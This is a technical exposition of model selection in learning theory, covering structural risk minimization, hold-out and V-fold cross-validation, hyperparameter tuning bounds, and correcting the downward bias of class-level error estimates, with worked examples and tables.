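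A hypothesis set with infinite VC dimension has to be divided into classes. Sterkenburg proves that for any such set, any reference hypothesis in it and any large enough n, there is a distribution on which, with probability above 1/45, ERM's risk exceeds that of the reference by at least 1/48. But the theory doesn't tell the learner which division to use. The learner could even put a single complicated hypothesis in its own class, first in the list, where its penalty would be tiny. This is legitimate if the learner does it before seeing the data, but a learner who first finds a hypothesis that fits the sample and then puts it first has no guarantee.

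The division into classes matters for hold-out too, because it determines which candidates the learner trains. If all hypotheses are in one class, the learner chooses among them by training alone, and selection adds no excess risk. The learner chooses entirely on the validation part if each hypothesis is its own class, because training then has only one hypothesis per class to choose from.

### Near-identical candidates

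The union bound adds up failure probabilities, and the sum is close to the actual probability of any failure only if the failures rarely coincide. For 1,000 copies of one predictor, the resulting bound on excess risk still contains ln 1,000, although it makes no difference which copy the learner picks.

The same holds approximately for candidates that are merely similar. If two candidates disagree on a fraction p of inputs, their risks under 0-1 loss differ by at most p, so choosing the worse one increases the risk by at most p. The difference between their validation errors has a standard deviation of at most √(p/n_v). For n_v = 2,000, this is 0.016 when they disagree on half the inputs and 0.002 when they disagree on 1%. The validation errors of similar candidates are too high or too low together, which leaves their ranking almost unchanged.

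A better bound uses the number of distinct labelings instead of the number of candidates, as the VC bound for ERM does. There are uncountably many rules of the form "positive if x > λ" with λ between 0 and 1, but on any 4,000 distinct inputs they produce at most 4,001 labelings. The bound on the excess risk from choosing among these rules on the validation part depends on the logarithm of the number of labelings.

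### Counting the classes that a sample can distinguish

Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, apply this idea to whole classes. They call two classes equivalent on a set of points if both produce the same labelings of those points. For functions that can leave some inputs unlabeled, their definition requires the two classes to produce the same labelings of every subset of the points. The growth parameter τ(n) of a collection of classes is the largest number of non-equivalent classes on any n points.

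For a single class, τ(n) is 1. In the intervals problem, the list H_1, H_2, … is infinite, but every class from H_n onwards produces all possible labelings of n points. So τ(n) = n, and its logarithm is only 9.2 for n = 10,000. In a tree of clusters, suppose class i contains the hypotheses that give one label to each cluster at level i. Even a million levels yield at most n distinguishable classes, because each merger that affects the sample reduces the number of clusters that contain sample points.

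The learner in effect tries every way of holding out data. For every class and every short sequence of sample points, it trains a predictor on those points alone. It then chooses the predictor with the smallest sum of error on the sample and a penalty that grows with the number of training points and with ln τ(n). Each predictor is a majority vote of about ln n simpler ones, each trained on about 3d points, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

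The proof first fixes which positions in the sample hold the training points. The other examples are then independent of the predictors, as in an ordinary hold-out. Equivalent classes must also yield the same predictions on these examples, and ERM does not ensure this, because it may break ties differently in each class. Pour and Ben-David therefore use one-inclusion graph predictors, which choose the label of a new input using only the labelings that the class allows on the training points and that input together. For each choice of positions, the collection then produces at most τ(n) different sets of predictions. A union bound over these sets and over all choices of positions completes the proof.

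The result is their Theorem 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the output is at most

min { inf R(h) over H + O( √( ( (d_H + ln τ(2n)) ln² n + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) ) },

where the minimum runs over all classes H in the collection and d_H is the VC dimension of H. There are no weights, so a good class loses nothing by coming late on a list. Theorem 5 replaces d_H and τ by smaller quantities that depend on the distribution and count only what is likely to occur on a sample from it.

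Small growth is sufficient for this kind of learning but not necessary. Pour and Ben-David describe a collection on n points with at least 2^n non-equivalent classes, for which Theorem 3 gives no useful bound. Yet the union of these classes has VC dimension at most log n, so ERM on the union learns the collection well.

### How much better than SRM?

Proposition 6 gives a case where SRM does no better than guessing and the new learner succeeds. Inputs are natural numbers. Class k contains one special hypothesis that labels about half of a certain stretch of numbers 0, while the hypotheses in every other class label nearly all of that stretch 1. Class k also contains enough other hypotheses, which differ elsewhere, to give it VC dimension k. Pour and Ben-David pick a class with a tiny weight, draw inputs uniformly from its stretch and label them with its special hypothesis. That hypothesis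 has zero training error, but its penalty is so large that SRM outputs a constant label instead and has error 1/2. The new learner's error is of order √( (ln² n + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

The proposition holds for every choice of weights, provided the sample size and weights are fixed before the distribution, which may depend on both. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out the same order in the no-free-lunch theorem, where each sample size has its own bad distribution. If the distribution is fixed first, the penalty of the good class shrinks as n grows, and SRM eventually chooses that class.

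SRM rejects the special hypothesis when its penalty exceeds 1/2. If SRM uses the VC dimension that the class shows on the sample, this happens roughly when ln(1/w_k) > n/4, taking the constant in the penalty as 1 and ignoring small terms. With n = 2,000 and weights of order 1/k², SRM fails only for classes beyond about number 10^108, and for class one million, about 110 examples are enough to avoid the failure. With weights of 2^(−k) and n = 2,000, SRM fails from class 722 onwards, so the failure comes mostly from the steep weights. At the same sample size, an SRM learner that uses the worst-case VC dimension k fails for classes above 500, whatever the weights. The new learner's success also depends on avoiding the worst-case dimension, so it follows from Theorem 5 but not from Theorem 3, whose bound contains the full VC dimension k.

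Ordinary hold-out without weights also solves this case. Once the training part contains a 0, ERM in the good class outputs the special hypothesis, which has zero validation error. The list of candidates is infinite, but nearly all the others make the same predictions on the stretch, labeling all of it 1. However, ordinary hold-out lacks a general guarantee in terms of τ because of the ties in ERM.

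The factor ln² n in Theorem 3 also makes the error term much larger. Ignoring constants, the error term for the intervals problem with d = 100 and n = 10,000 is √(109.9 × 84.8 / 10,000), or about 0.97, while the SRM term with weights of order 1/k² is about 0.10. Theorem 3 gives the smaller term only if ln(1/w_k) is more than about 80 times d_k.

Computation is a further obstacle. With n = 1,000 and a class of VC dimension 1, a vote of seven predictors trained on three points each uses 21 points, and the learner has to try all 1,000^21 = 10^63 sequences of that length. SRM can be infeasible too. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David consider all computer programs of up to 1,000 bits. A sample of moderate size is enough to choose among them, but no learner can search through 2^1000 programs. On the intervals problem, however, SRM needs only one run of ERM per class. Pour and Ben-David have shown that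 a learner can do without weights, but they have not shown that their method should replace SRM or hold-out.

### Continuous hyperparameters

Many learning methods have continuous settings, called hyperparameters, such as the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. Each value yields a different predictor from the same training part, so a learner who tunes a hyperparameter on the validation part is choosing among uncountably many candidates.

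The growth parameter can handle some of these cases. Pour and Ben-David consider hypotheses that must give the same label to any two points closer than r, where r can be any positive number. The class changes on the sample only when r passes the distance between two sample points, so τ(n) is of order n². For n = 10,000 there are about 50 million pairs, and ln τ(n) is about 18. SRM would need a list of values of r chosen in advance, and the best r might lie between two of them.

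If predictions vary smoothly with the hyperparameters, a grid gives a simple bound. Suppose there are J hyperparameters, each with a range of length Δ. Suppose also that the loss on any example is between 0 and 1 and changes by at most C times the largest change in any hyperparameter. A grid with (CΔ/(2ε))^J points then has a point near every setting, in the sense that their losses differ by at most ε on every example. The learner doesn't have to restrict its search to the grid, which appears only in the proof. Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the grid points, and allowing for the differences of ε, bounds the selection cost by

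2 √( ( J ln(CΔ/(2ε)) + ln(2/δ) ) / (2n_v) ) + 4ε.

With CΔ = 10, n_v = 2,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1/2,000, the grid has 10,000 points per hyperparameter. The bound is 0.116 for one hyperparameter and 0.225 for five. A finite list of 2,000 candidates had a bound of 0.106, so tuning one smooth hyperparameter over its whole range gives a bound only slightly larger.

Feng and Simon (2019), in *An analysis of the cost of hyper-parameter selection via split-sample validation*, prove a sharper result for regression with squared error. They assume that the prediction at each validation input is Lipschitz in the hyperparameters, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the change in the setting. They measure the excess risk over the true regression function at the validation inputs. Let E_best be the excess risk of the best setting. Then tuning J hyperparameters adds at most a term of order

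J ln(n CΔ) / n_v + √( E_best × J ln(n CΔ) / n_v ),

where C is now the root-mean-square Lipschitz constant over the validation inputs. As an illustration, take CΔ = 1, n = 10,000, n_v = 2,000 and E_best = 0.04, and set the constants in the bound to 1. Tuning two hyperparameters then adds about 0.03, and tuning ten adds about 0.09.

In a model with a fixed number of parameters, the estimation error is typically of order (number of parameters)/n. Feng and Simon conclude that each hyperparameter adds roughly as much error as one more parameter. For more flexible models, E_best falls more slowly, like n_t^(−ω) for some ω between 0 and 1. The error from tuning a fixed number of hyperparameters then becomes negligible by comparison as the sample grows. The number of hyperparameters can even grow like n_v n_t^(−ω) / ln n without slowing the rate. Feng and Simon take this as a reason to try methods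 with many penalty parameters, which researchers had avoided partly for fear of overfitting.

The smoothness condition can fail when a penalty is close to zero, because a tiny change in the penalty may then greatly change the fitted model. Feng and Simon allow the smallest penalty value to shrink like a power of n. In the penalized regressions they study, C then grows at most like a power of n. Since only ln C enters the bound, the cost rises by no more than a constant factor.

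The cost depends on more than the number of hyperparameters. Sterkenburg mentions the functions sin(αx), which have a single parameter α but infinite VC dimension when their sign gives the label. If the inputs come from a continuous distribution and α can be any real number, some value of α almost surely fits all the validation labels, even random ones, so the winner's validation error is zero whatever its risk. If the predictions are instead the values of sin(αx), with x between 0 and 1 and α between 0 and a million, the bound of Feng and Simon applies with C at most 1, and its factor J ln(n CΔ) is at most about 23 for n = 10,000.

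## How much data to hold out, and whether to retrain

The learner cannot train on the examples it holds out. Penalty rules such as structural risk minimization let it train on the whole sample, so we should ask whether to hold out data at all before choosing how much.

### Hold-out against two penalty rules

Kearns and colleagues compared the two approaches on the intervals problem. They kept the 100-segment target and the 20% label noise of their experiment on training error and drew samples of up to 3,000 examples, with 10 trials at each sample size. Hold-out validated on a tenth of the sample. The two penalty rules trained on all n examples and chose the class with the lowest score. If e_d is the minimum training error in H_d, the scores were

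- e_d + (d/n)(1 + √(1 + e_d n/d)) for Guaranteed Risk Minimization (GRM), a form of structural risk minimization,
- H(e_d) + H(d/n) for Minimum Description Length (MDL), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is roughly the number of bits per example that it takes to describe the step function and its mistakes on the sample.

MDL had the lowest true error up to about 1,000 examples, and GRM had the lowest from there to about 2,500. Beyond that the three methods were close, with hold-out slightly behind. Hold-out's error stayed fairly close to that of the better penalty rule throughout, and it was much lower than each rule's error at the sample sizes where that rule did badly.

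The number of segments that each method chose explains these results. GRM chose too few until n reached about 1,500. MDL at first fitted every noisy label, which takes about 0.32n + 36 segments and gives a score of H(0.32 + 36/n). The right class scores about H(0.2) + H(100/n). At n = 2,000, fitting the noise scores 0.92 and the right class scores 1.01, so MDL fits the noise. At n = 4,000 the scores are 0.91 and 0.89, so MDL chooses the right class. When Kearns and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, MDL was still fitting the noise at n = 15,000, and by the same calculation it would switch to the right class near n = 36,000. Hold-out approached 100 segments faster than GRM but kept fluctuating around that number, which made it slightly less accurate on large samples.

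A better penalty would not remove the problem entirely. Kearns and colleagues prove that for every sample size there are two learning problems, and any rule whose score increases with training error and with d/n does badly on at least one of them. In one, the target is constant and the labels are noisy, so the smallest class is best even though training error falls steadily as d grows. In the other, each label is the parity of n/2 input bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd), and H_d contains the parities that use only the first d bits. Training error stays well above zero until d reaches n/2, where both it and the risk drop to zero.

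Training error in the noisy problem is at least as high as in the parity problem at small d, and it also reaches zero by d = n/2. A rule that prefers d = n/2 to a small d in the parity problem must therefore also prefer it in the noisy problem, where it is a bad choice. Hold-out does well on both problems because it measures the risk directly. Both problems depend on n, and Kearns and colleagues concede that parity may be atypical of what people learn in practice.

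They also bound how far hold-out can fall behind. Let M be any method that picks one of the trained hypotheses and never picks a d above some fixed power of n. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk of hold-out on n examples ≤ risk of M on n_t examples + O( √( ln(n/δ) / n_v ) ).

If M uses only the training part, its output is one of the candidates hold-out chooses from, so its risk is at least that of the best candidate. Hold-out's risk exceeds the best candidate's by at most the selection cost, so it exceeds M's by at most the same amount. This bound holds on each problem separately, so we don't need to compare worst cases.

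Hold-out can therefore lose badly only if M improves a great deal between n_t and n examples. This happens, for instance, when the label is the parity of an unknown subset of 950 bits and there are 1,000 noise-free examples. Each example gives a linear equation in 950 unknowns, and 1,000 random equations almost certainly determine them all. If the learner holds out 100 examples, the other 900 leave at least 50 unknowns free. The learner then has to guess among at least 2^50 parities that fit the training data, and every wrong one errs on half of all inputs. Such large improvements are rare in ordinary problems. If the estimation error falls like 1/√n, training on 90% of the sample raises it by only about 5%.

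Blanchard and Massart (2006), in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"*, concluded that theory could not justify preferring penalties, or any other method that trains on the whole sample, to hold-out. Hold-out is expected to lose a factor of about 2 when it trains on half the data, but the bounds for penalty rules had constants so large that they hid the advantage of penalties. Blanchard and Massart proposed using the data to find the smallest penalty at which the rule stops choosing very large models, and then doubling it. They saw a clear need for penalties when observations are independent but have different distributions, as in regression at fixed inputs, because the validation part may then be a poor guide to the rest.

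### The best fraction to hold out

Let γ = n_v/n be the fraction that the learner holds out. Suppose that the same class, with VC dimension d, is best for every split. Its approximation error does not depend on γ. The other two terms in the bound on the risk add up to

f(γ) = a/√(1 − γ) + b/√γ,

where a = √(d/n) comes from the estimation error and b = √(ln K / (2n)) from the expected selection cost. This function is convex, and its derivative is zero when a(1 − γ)^(−3/2) = bγ^(−3/2). Solving for γ gives

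γ = 1 / (1 + (a/b)^(2/3)).

A larger class gains more from extra training data, so its best γ is smaller. For fixed d and K, both a and b shrink like 1/√n, so the best γ is the same at every sample size. The formula is fairly insensitive to errors in the constants, since an error of a factor of 8 in a/b changes the ratio of training to validation examples by a factor of 4.

The following table gives f(γ) for n = 10,000 and K = 20.

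| d | Best γ | f at best γ | f(0.05) | f(0.1) | f(0.2) | f(0.5) | f(0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.072 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.077 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.274 | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.334 | 0.461 |

The best fraction to hold out varies from 0.13 to 0.35, but always holding out a fifth keeps f within 5% of its minimum. Holding out too much raises f by a larger percentage when the best class is large. At γ = 0.75, f is 29% above its minimum for d = 10 and 69% above it for d = 500.

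Kearns had already found this pattern for the intervals problem. For a target with s segments he uses a = √(s/n) and b = √(log n / n), because the number of candidates grows with the sample. The general formula then becomes

γ = (log n / s)^(1/3) / (1 + (log n / s)^(1/3)).

Kearns reports 0.524 for n = 10,000 and s = 10, which is the value for base-2 logarithms. Natural logarithms give 0.493. The difference does not affect his argument, which relies only on the formula's general behaviour. He finds the same behaviour for approximation errors that decay like a power of d and for linear classifiers with at most d nonzero weights.

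If the best class gets larger as the sample grows, the best fraction to hold out does change with n. With approximation errors of 1/d, the lowest sum of approximation and estimation error is 3/(4n_t)^(1/3). This sum falls more slowly than the excess risk from selection, so the best γ shrinks as n grows. For K = 20, it is about 0.27 at n = 10,000 and 0.18 at n = 1,000,000.

Kearns tested his predictions on samples of 5,000 examples from targets with 10, 100 and 500 segments, flipping each label with probability 0.3. He ran hold-out with many values of γ, computed the true error of each selected hypothesis and averaged 10 trials per point. With 10 segments, any γ between 0.10 and 0.50 was nearly optimal. With 100 segments, 0.50 was clearly too large. A γ of about 0.10 did nearly as well as the best value for all three targets.

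With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20 for these targets, which is more held-out data than was necessary. A likely reason is that neighbouring classes often produce almost the same step function, so the choice needs fewer validation examples than the union bound implies. Label noise doesn't explain the gap, because it inflates both terms of the bound by the same factor. Ten trials per point on one artificial problem aren't enough to determine the exact fraction, but both the formula and the experiment support holding out much less than half when the best class is large.

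### Finding the right class

Sometimes the goal is to identify the right class rather than to achieve low risk, as when a scientist wants to know whether a variable has any effect at all. This can require a far larger validation set.

A small regression problem shows why. The labels are normally distributed with variance 1, the loss is squared error, and the learner ignores the inputs. One class contains only the constant 0. The other contains all constants, and ERM in it outputs the average t of the training labels. Suppose that the true mean is 0, so the smaller class is right. If v is the average of the validation labels, the validation error of t minus that of 0 is

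t² − 2tv.

Hold-out chooses the larger class when this is negative, that is, when v has the same sign as t and is more than half its size. Since t and v have standard deviations 1/√n_t and 1/√n_v, the probability of a wrong choice depends only on the ratio of the two parts:

P(wrong class) = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan( (1/2) √(n_v/n_t) ).

This chance of choosing the wrong class is 42% if the learner holds out a fifth of the sample, 35% for a half, 19% for nine tenths and 6% for 99%. Collecting more data while holding out the same fraction γ does not reduce it. For the probability of choosing the right class to approach 1, γ must approach 1 as the sample grows. Shao proved this in 1993 for choosing variables in linear regression.

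Choosing the larger class by mistake hardly affects prediction. With n = 10,000 and a fifth held out, it adds at most 1/8,000 to the risk on average. A learner who held out 99% would choose the wrong class less often, but whenever the larger class was the right one, its predictor would have an expected excess risk of 1/100 over the best constant. Arlot and Lerasle (2018), in *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation*, cite Yang's result that no method can, in general, both find the right class and achieve the lowest possible risk.

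The two goals conflict less when predictors improve slowly with more data. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) considers a worse candidate whose excess risk shrinks like n^(−α), with α below 1. A validation part whose size n_v grows faster than n^α is then enough to identify the better candidate. The difference between the two candidates' losses on one example has variance of order n^(−α), so the difference between their validation errors has a standard deviation of order √(n^(−α)/n_v). This is small compared with a gap in risk of order n^(−α) once n_v is much larger than n^α. For α = 1/2, any fixed fraction of the sample is enough. Yang showed in 2007 that when regression methods learn this slowly, the validation part can even be a vanishing share of the sample.

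### Retraining the chosen class on the whole sample

After choosing a class, many learners run ERM in it again on all n examples, including the validation examples. Let g be the resulting predictor.

Retraining on the whole sample usually helps. With approximation errors of 1/d again, n = 10,000 and an even split, the best class for 5,000 examples has d = 27 and a risk of about 0.111. Retraining it on the whole sample lowers the risk to 0.089. The best class for 10,000 examples has d = 34 and a risk of 0.088. The learner chose a class that is slightly too small for the full sample, but this raises the risk by only about 0.001, while retraining lowers it by about 0.022.

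The hold-out guarantee does not cover g, however. It concerns the candidate ĥ_k̂, whose errors on the validation part the learner counted. The retrained predictor is a different function, and no examples remain on which to test it. For ERM we can still prove something weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ERM bound holds in all K classes at once, and so also in the chosen one. The class-level error of H_k̂ is at most R(ĥ_k̂), because ĥ_k̂ belongs to that class. Together these facts give

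R(g) ≤ R(ĥ_k̂) + C √( (d_k̂ + ln(K/δ)) / n ).

So the bound for g is worse than the bound for the predictor it replaces by about one estimation error of the chosen class. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* avoids this by training in the chosen class on a fresh sample that was not used to choose the class. The ERM bound then applies directly, but this requires additional data.

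Without assumptions about the learner, retraining can make the selected predictor much worse. Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, construct a learner that behaves differently on samples of even and odd size. An extreme version outputs a perfect predictor when the sample size is even and the exact opposite of that predictor when it is odd. With n = 10,001 and n_t = 8,000, hold-out selects a predictor with risk 0, and retraining replaces it with one that has risk 1. Nobody would use such a learner, but the hold-out guarantee applies to it as it does to any other.

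A standard method can also get worse with more data. Suppose that there are 1,000 independent standard normal inputs and the label is a linear function of them plus noise. The linear function has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. With fewer than 1,000 examples, many linear functions fit the data perfectly, and a common choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. If it uses m examples, with m below 999, its expected excess risk over the true function is

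(1 − m/1000) + 0.25m / (999 − m).

A learner with 990 examples who trains on half of them has an expected excess risk of 0.75. Always predicting 0 has an excess risk of 1, so hold-out will usually choose the linear class. Retraining on all 990 examples then raises the expected excess risk to 27.5. With nearly as many examples as coefficients, a perfect fit requires huge coefficients that mostly reproduce noise. The risk peaks near this point and falls again with more examples, a pattern known as "double descent".

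Retraining is safe when the estimation error falls steadily with n. Arlot and Lerasle study such a case, in which the learner estimates a probability density and the loss is the integrated squared difference from the true density. The classes might be histograms with different numbers of bins. If the learner chooses a class by hold-out and retrains it on all the data, its loss is, with high probability, at most about n/n_t times that of the best retrained class, plus a small remainder. The factor n/n_t is 1.25 when the learner holds out a fifth of the data. Before retraining, the estimation error is n/n_t times what it will be afterwards, so hold-out is biased towards classes that are a little too small.

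### What V-fold cross-validation averages

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and validation. The learner divides the sample into V equal folds. For each class, it leaves out one fold at a time, runs ERM on the others and computes the error on the fold it left out. It then chooses the class with the lowest average of these V errors and usually runs ERM over that class on the whole sample. With this last step, the procedure takes KV + 1 runs of ERM. If V = n, each fold is a single example, and the method is called leave-one-out cross-validation.

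In V-fold cross-validation, the score of a class is the average held-out loss of V predictors, each trained on n(1 − 1/V) examples. The learner outputs none of these predictors. The expected score is the expected risk of ERM at that smaller sample size.

The proof for hold-out conditions on the training part. We can't do this for all V folds at once, because the examples in each fold also helped to train the predictors tested on the other folds. We can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each fold separately and take a union bound over all KV predictors, but this loses the benefit of averaging. With n = 10,000, V = 10, K = 20 and δ = 0.05, the margin for each score is 0.067, compared with 0.058 for a single hold-out with 1,000 validation examples. The resulting bound also covers only the average risk of the V predictors, not the risk of the retrained one. Kearns and colleagues could not extend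 their general theorems to multi-fold methods for lack of independence.

An example from Kearns and Ron shows how strong the dependence can be. Inputs are whole numbers from 0 to N − 1, with N even, and every label is 0. The learner computes a shift t, the sum of the inputs in its sample modulo N. Its hypothesis labels x as 1 if (t + x) mod N is below N/2, and as 0 otherwise. Every such hypothesis errs on half of all inputs. When the learner leaves out an example x, the shift becomes t − x, so whether it errs on x depends only on (t − x) + x = t. All n tests therefore have the same result, and the leave-one-out estimate is always 0 or 1, although the risk is 1/2.

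This learner does not minimize training error. For ERM in a class of VC dimension d, Kearns and Ron prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the leave-one-out estimate is within order √((d/n) ln(n/d)) / δ of the risk. They call this a sanity check because training error has a guarantee of the same order in d and n, with a much better dependence on δ.

Leave-one-out can also be inaccurate for ERM over a very small class. Suppose labels are fair coin flips and the class contains only the two constant predictors, so ERM outputs the majority label. If the sample has equally many labels of each kind, leaving out any example gives the other label the majority, and ERM errs on the example left out. The estimate is then 1, while the risk is 1/2. For n = 10,000 this happens with probability 0.008, which is enough to raise the mean squared error of the estimate to about 0.002, roughly 80 times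 that of the average loss on 10,000 fresh examples.

In *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026) show that other numbers of folds have a milder form of the same problem. On random labels, the mean squared error of V-fold cross-validation for the majority rule is of order √V/n. They prove that every ERM learner has a distribution on which the error is at least of this order. A single fold gives an error of order V/n, and n fresh examples would give 1/n. In the worst case, then, averaging over the folds gives only part of the reduction in error that n independent tests would give. They also find a mistake in Kearns and Ron's theorem that leave-one-out cannot be accurate if removing one example often changes the learner's risk. Their counterexample is an unstable learner for which cross-validation makes no error.

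These results are about estimating a single risk. A learner comparing classes needs only the differences between scores to be accurate, so errors that shift all scores equally don't affect the choice. In the coin-flip example, the choice of class could not affect the risk.

### The number of folds

*The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025) states that there is "still no principled way" to choose the number of folds. The most precise results come from Arlot and Lerasle, who work with density estimation because its scores have exact formulas.

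The number of folds affects the bias and variance of the scores. Suppose that a class has estimation error D/n when it trains on the whole sample. Its training error is then 2D/n below its risk on average, because fitting lowers the training error by D/n and raises the risk by the same amount. Cross-validation trains on a fraction (V − 1)/V of the data, so its score is too high by D/(n(V − 1)). It therefore acts like a penalty that is 1 + 1/(2(V − 1)) times the right one, which is 1.5 times for two folds and 1.06 times for ten. Burman's 1989 correction removes this bias by adding the training error of the full-sample predictor to each class's score and subtracting the average error of the V fold predictors on the whole sample.

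With high probability, the loss of the retrained winner is at most about V/(V − 1) times that of the best retrained class, plus a remainder. With the correction, the factor approaches 1 for every V. If the number of classes is at most a power of n, the remainder is of order (ln n)²/n, which is negligible when the best loss falls more slowly. Upper bounds alone cannot show that one method is better than another, but Arlot had shown in 2008 that, for least-squares regression, uncorrected cross-validation with a fixed V stays a constant factor above the best loss, while the corrected version does not. In these settings, a method that trains on the whole sample can now be justified theoretically, which Blanchard and Massart thought out of reach in 2006.

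As for the variance, Arlot and Lerasle prove that the difference between the corrected scores of two classes has variance

A + (1 + 4/(V − 1) − 1/n) B,

where A and B do not depend on V. The factor of B falls from 5 to 2 between two folds and five, and only from 1.4 to 1 between ten folds and leave-one-out. They argue that a smaller variance leads to better choices, but this step is a heuristic, which they checked by simulation.

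The simulations used 10,000 samples of 500 observations from each of two densities. The classes were histograms with one bin width up to some point and another beyond it. The table shows the average ratio of the winner's loss to the lowest loss of any class.

| Folds | Density 1, corrected | Density 1, uncorrected | Density 2, corrected | Density 2, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.21 | 6.41 | 2.39 | 2.05 |
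| 5 | 7.47 | 6.27 | 2.16 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 6.89 | 6.24 | 2.11 | 2.05 |
| 500 | 6.35 | 6.34 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The corrected scores improve with V as the formula predicts, with most of the gain between two and five folds. The uncorrected scores hardly depend on V, and with few folds they do much better than the corrected ones. On these small samples it helped to favour small classes more than an unbiased score does, and the bias of cross-validation has this effect. The best penalty was about 2.5 times the unbiased one for the first density and 1.4 times for the second. Nobody yet knows how to choose this factor optimally from the data. Arlot and Lerasle conclude that five or ten folds will often be close to optimal, although other settings can behave differently.

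Their formulas also show how much a learner gains by using more than one split. For histograms with equal bins and large n, the variance of the difference between two scores has two components. With a single split that holds out a fifth of the sample, these components are 14.1 and 5 times their limits for leave-one-out. Averaging five independent random splits of the same size reduces the factors to 3.6 and 1.8. Five-fold cross-validation takes the same amount of training but reduces them to 2.3 and 1, because it validates on every example exactly once.

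## Estimating a class's best error before training in it

Hold-out trains a predictor in every class and then compares the predictors. A learner can instead choose the class first, using the validation part to estimate each class's class-level error, and then train only in that class on the training part.

The largest of several nested classes always has the lowest class-level error, so the learner has to either penalize complexity or choose the smallest class whose class-level error is close to the lowest. Both approaches require estimates of the class-level errors, and the obvious estimate is biased.

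### Why the lowest error in a class is too low

Let e_k be the lowest validation error of any predictor in H_k. For each fixed predictor h in H_k, e_k is at most R_v(h), whose average over samples is R(h). The average of e_k is therefore at most R(h) for every h in H_k, and so at most the class-level error. Holding out the validation examples does not prevent this downward bias, because the search for the lowest error uses those same examples.

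The bias grows with complexity. If the inputs are divided into d equally likely cells, the class of all functions that are constant on each cell has VC dimension d. When the labels are fair coin flips, every predictor has risk 1/2, so the class-level error is 1/2 for every d. Giving each cell the majority label of its validation examples minimizes the validation error. The table shows the average of this minimum for 2,000 validation examples spread evenly over the cells.

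| Cells d | Examples per cell | Average lowest validation error | Amount below class-level error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 0.437 | 0.063 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.377 | 0.123 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

When the cells hold many examples, the last column is about 0.4 √(d/n_v). A learner that picks the class with the lowest e_k would choose the one with 2,000 cells, although all the classes here are equally good.

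### Deriving the correction

To correct the bias, the learner adds c_k to e_k, where c_k is large enough that, with high probability, every predictor in H_k has risk at most its validation error plus c_k. When this holds, e_k + c_k is at least the class-level error. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over labelings give a suitable c_k.

1. Imagine a second sample of n_v fresh examples. Suppose that some h in H_k has a validation error at least ε below its risk. The fresh sample played no part in singling out h, so with probability at least 1/2 the error of h on it is at least R(h) − ε/2, provided that n_v ε² is at least 2 ln 2. The errors of h on the two samples then differ by at least ε/2. So the probability that such an h exists is at most twice the probability that some predictor in H_k shows a difference of ε/2.
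2. Pair each validation example with a fresh one, and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two counts as the validation example. This leaves the distribution of the two samples unchanged. The 2n_v inputs are now fixed, and H_k produces at most (2e n_v/d_k)^(d_k) labelings of them. For any one labeling, Hoeffding's inequality applied to the coin flips limits the probability of a difference of ε/2 to exp(−n_v ε²/8).

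The union bound over labelings gives

P( some h in H_k has R(h) − R_v(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 (2e n_v/d_k)^(d_k) exp(−n_v ε²/8).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

c_k = √( 8 (d_k ln(2e n_v/d_k) + ln(2/δ)) / n_v ),

which is of order √(d_k ln n_v / n_v). To cover K classes at once, the learner replaces δ by δ/K, which adds only 8 ln K to the numerator.

### What the reverse order costs

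With 2,000 validation examples and d = 50, √(d ln n_v / n_v) is about 0.44. Comparing 20 trained predictors on the same examples adds at most about 0.08 to the risk. The difference comes from the logarithm of the number of things compared, which is ln 20, or about 3, for the trained predictors and up to 50 ln 2,000, or about 380, for the labelings of a single class. Even 0.44 is too low, because it sets the constant to 1. With the constants from the derivation, c_k exceeds 1 and is useless.

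A finer analysis using chaining would remove the logarithm, as it does for ERM, but it can shrink the correction only so far. In the example with cells, the bias for d = 50 is 0.063, and any correction that holds for every distribution must be at least that large. By comparison, choosing among 20 trained predictors adds at most 0.027 to the excess risk on average.

Correcting the bias also does not pay for the training that follows. Suppose that the estimation error in class k is at most c_k, which is reasonable when the two parts are of similar size. If the learner minimizes e_k + c_k, it may pick a large class with a low class-level error and then lose more in training than it gained. It should minimize e_k + 2c_k instead. Since e_k is at most the validation error of a best predictor in H_k, which is close to the class-level error, the chosen class k̂ satisfies, with high probability,

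inf R(h) over H_k̂ + c_k̂ ≤ min { inf R(h) over H_k + 2c_k } + a term of order 1/√n_v.

The left-hand side bounds the risk after training. Complexity therefore adds to the learner's excess risk twice, whereas with hold-out it adds only once, in training. Hold-out then adds a selection term that does not depend on the VC dimensions.

Structural risk minimization uses the same kind of score, but computes it on all n examples and keeps the predictor it finds. A learner that trains by ERM therefore gains little from the reverse order. The reverse order does not save computation either, since finding e_k requires running ERM in H_k on the validation part.

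Estimating first is still useful when the learner only has to tell good classes from bad ones and a fixed gap separates the two, because a large enough sample makes the correction smaller than the gap. It is also useful when the class's best error can be estimated without searching the class. The learner can then judge a class with far fewer examples than it needs to train in it, which matters most when every training example costs money.

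### Hanneke and Moran's universal learner

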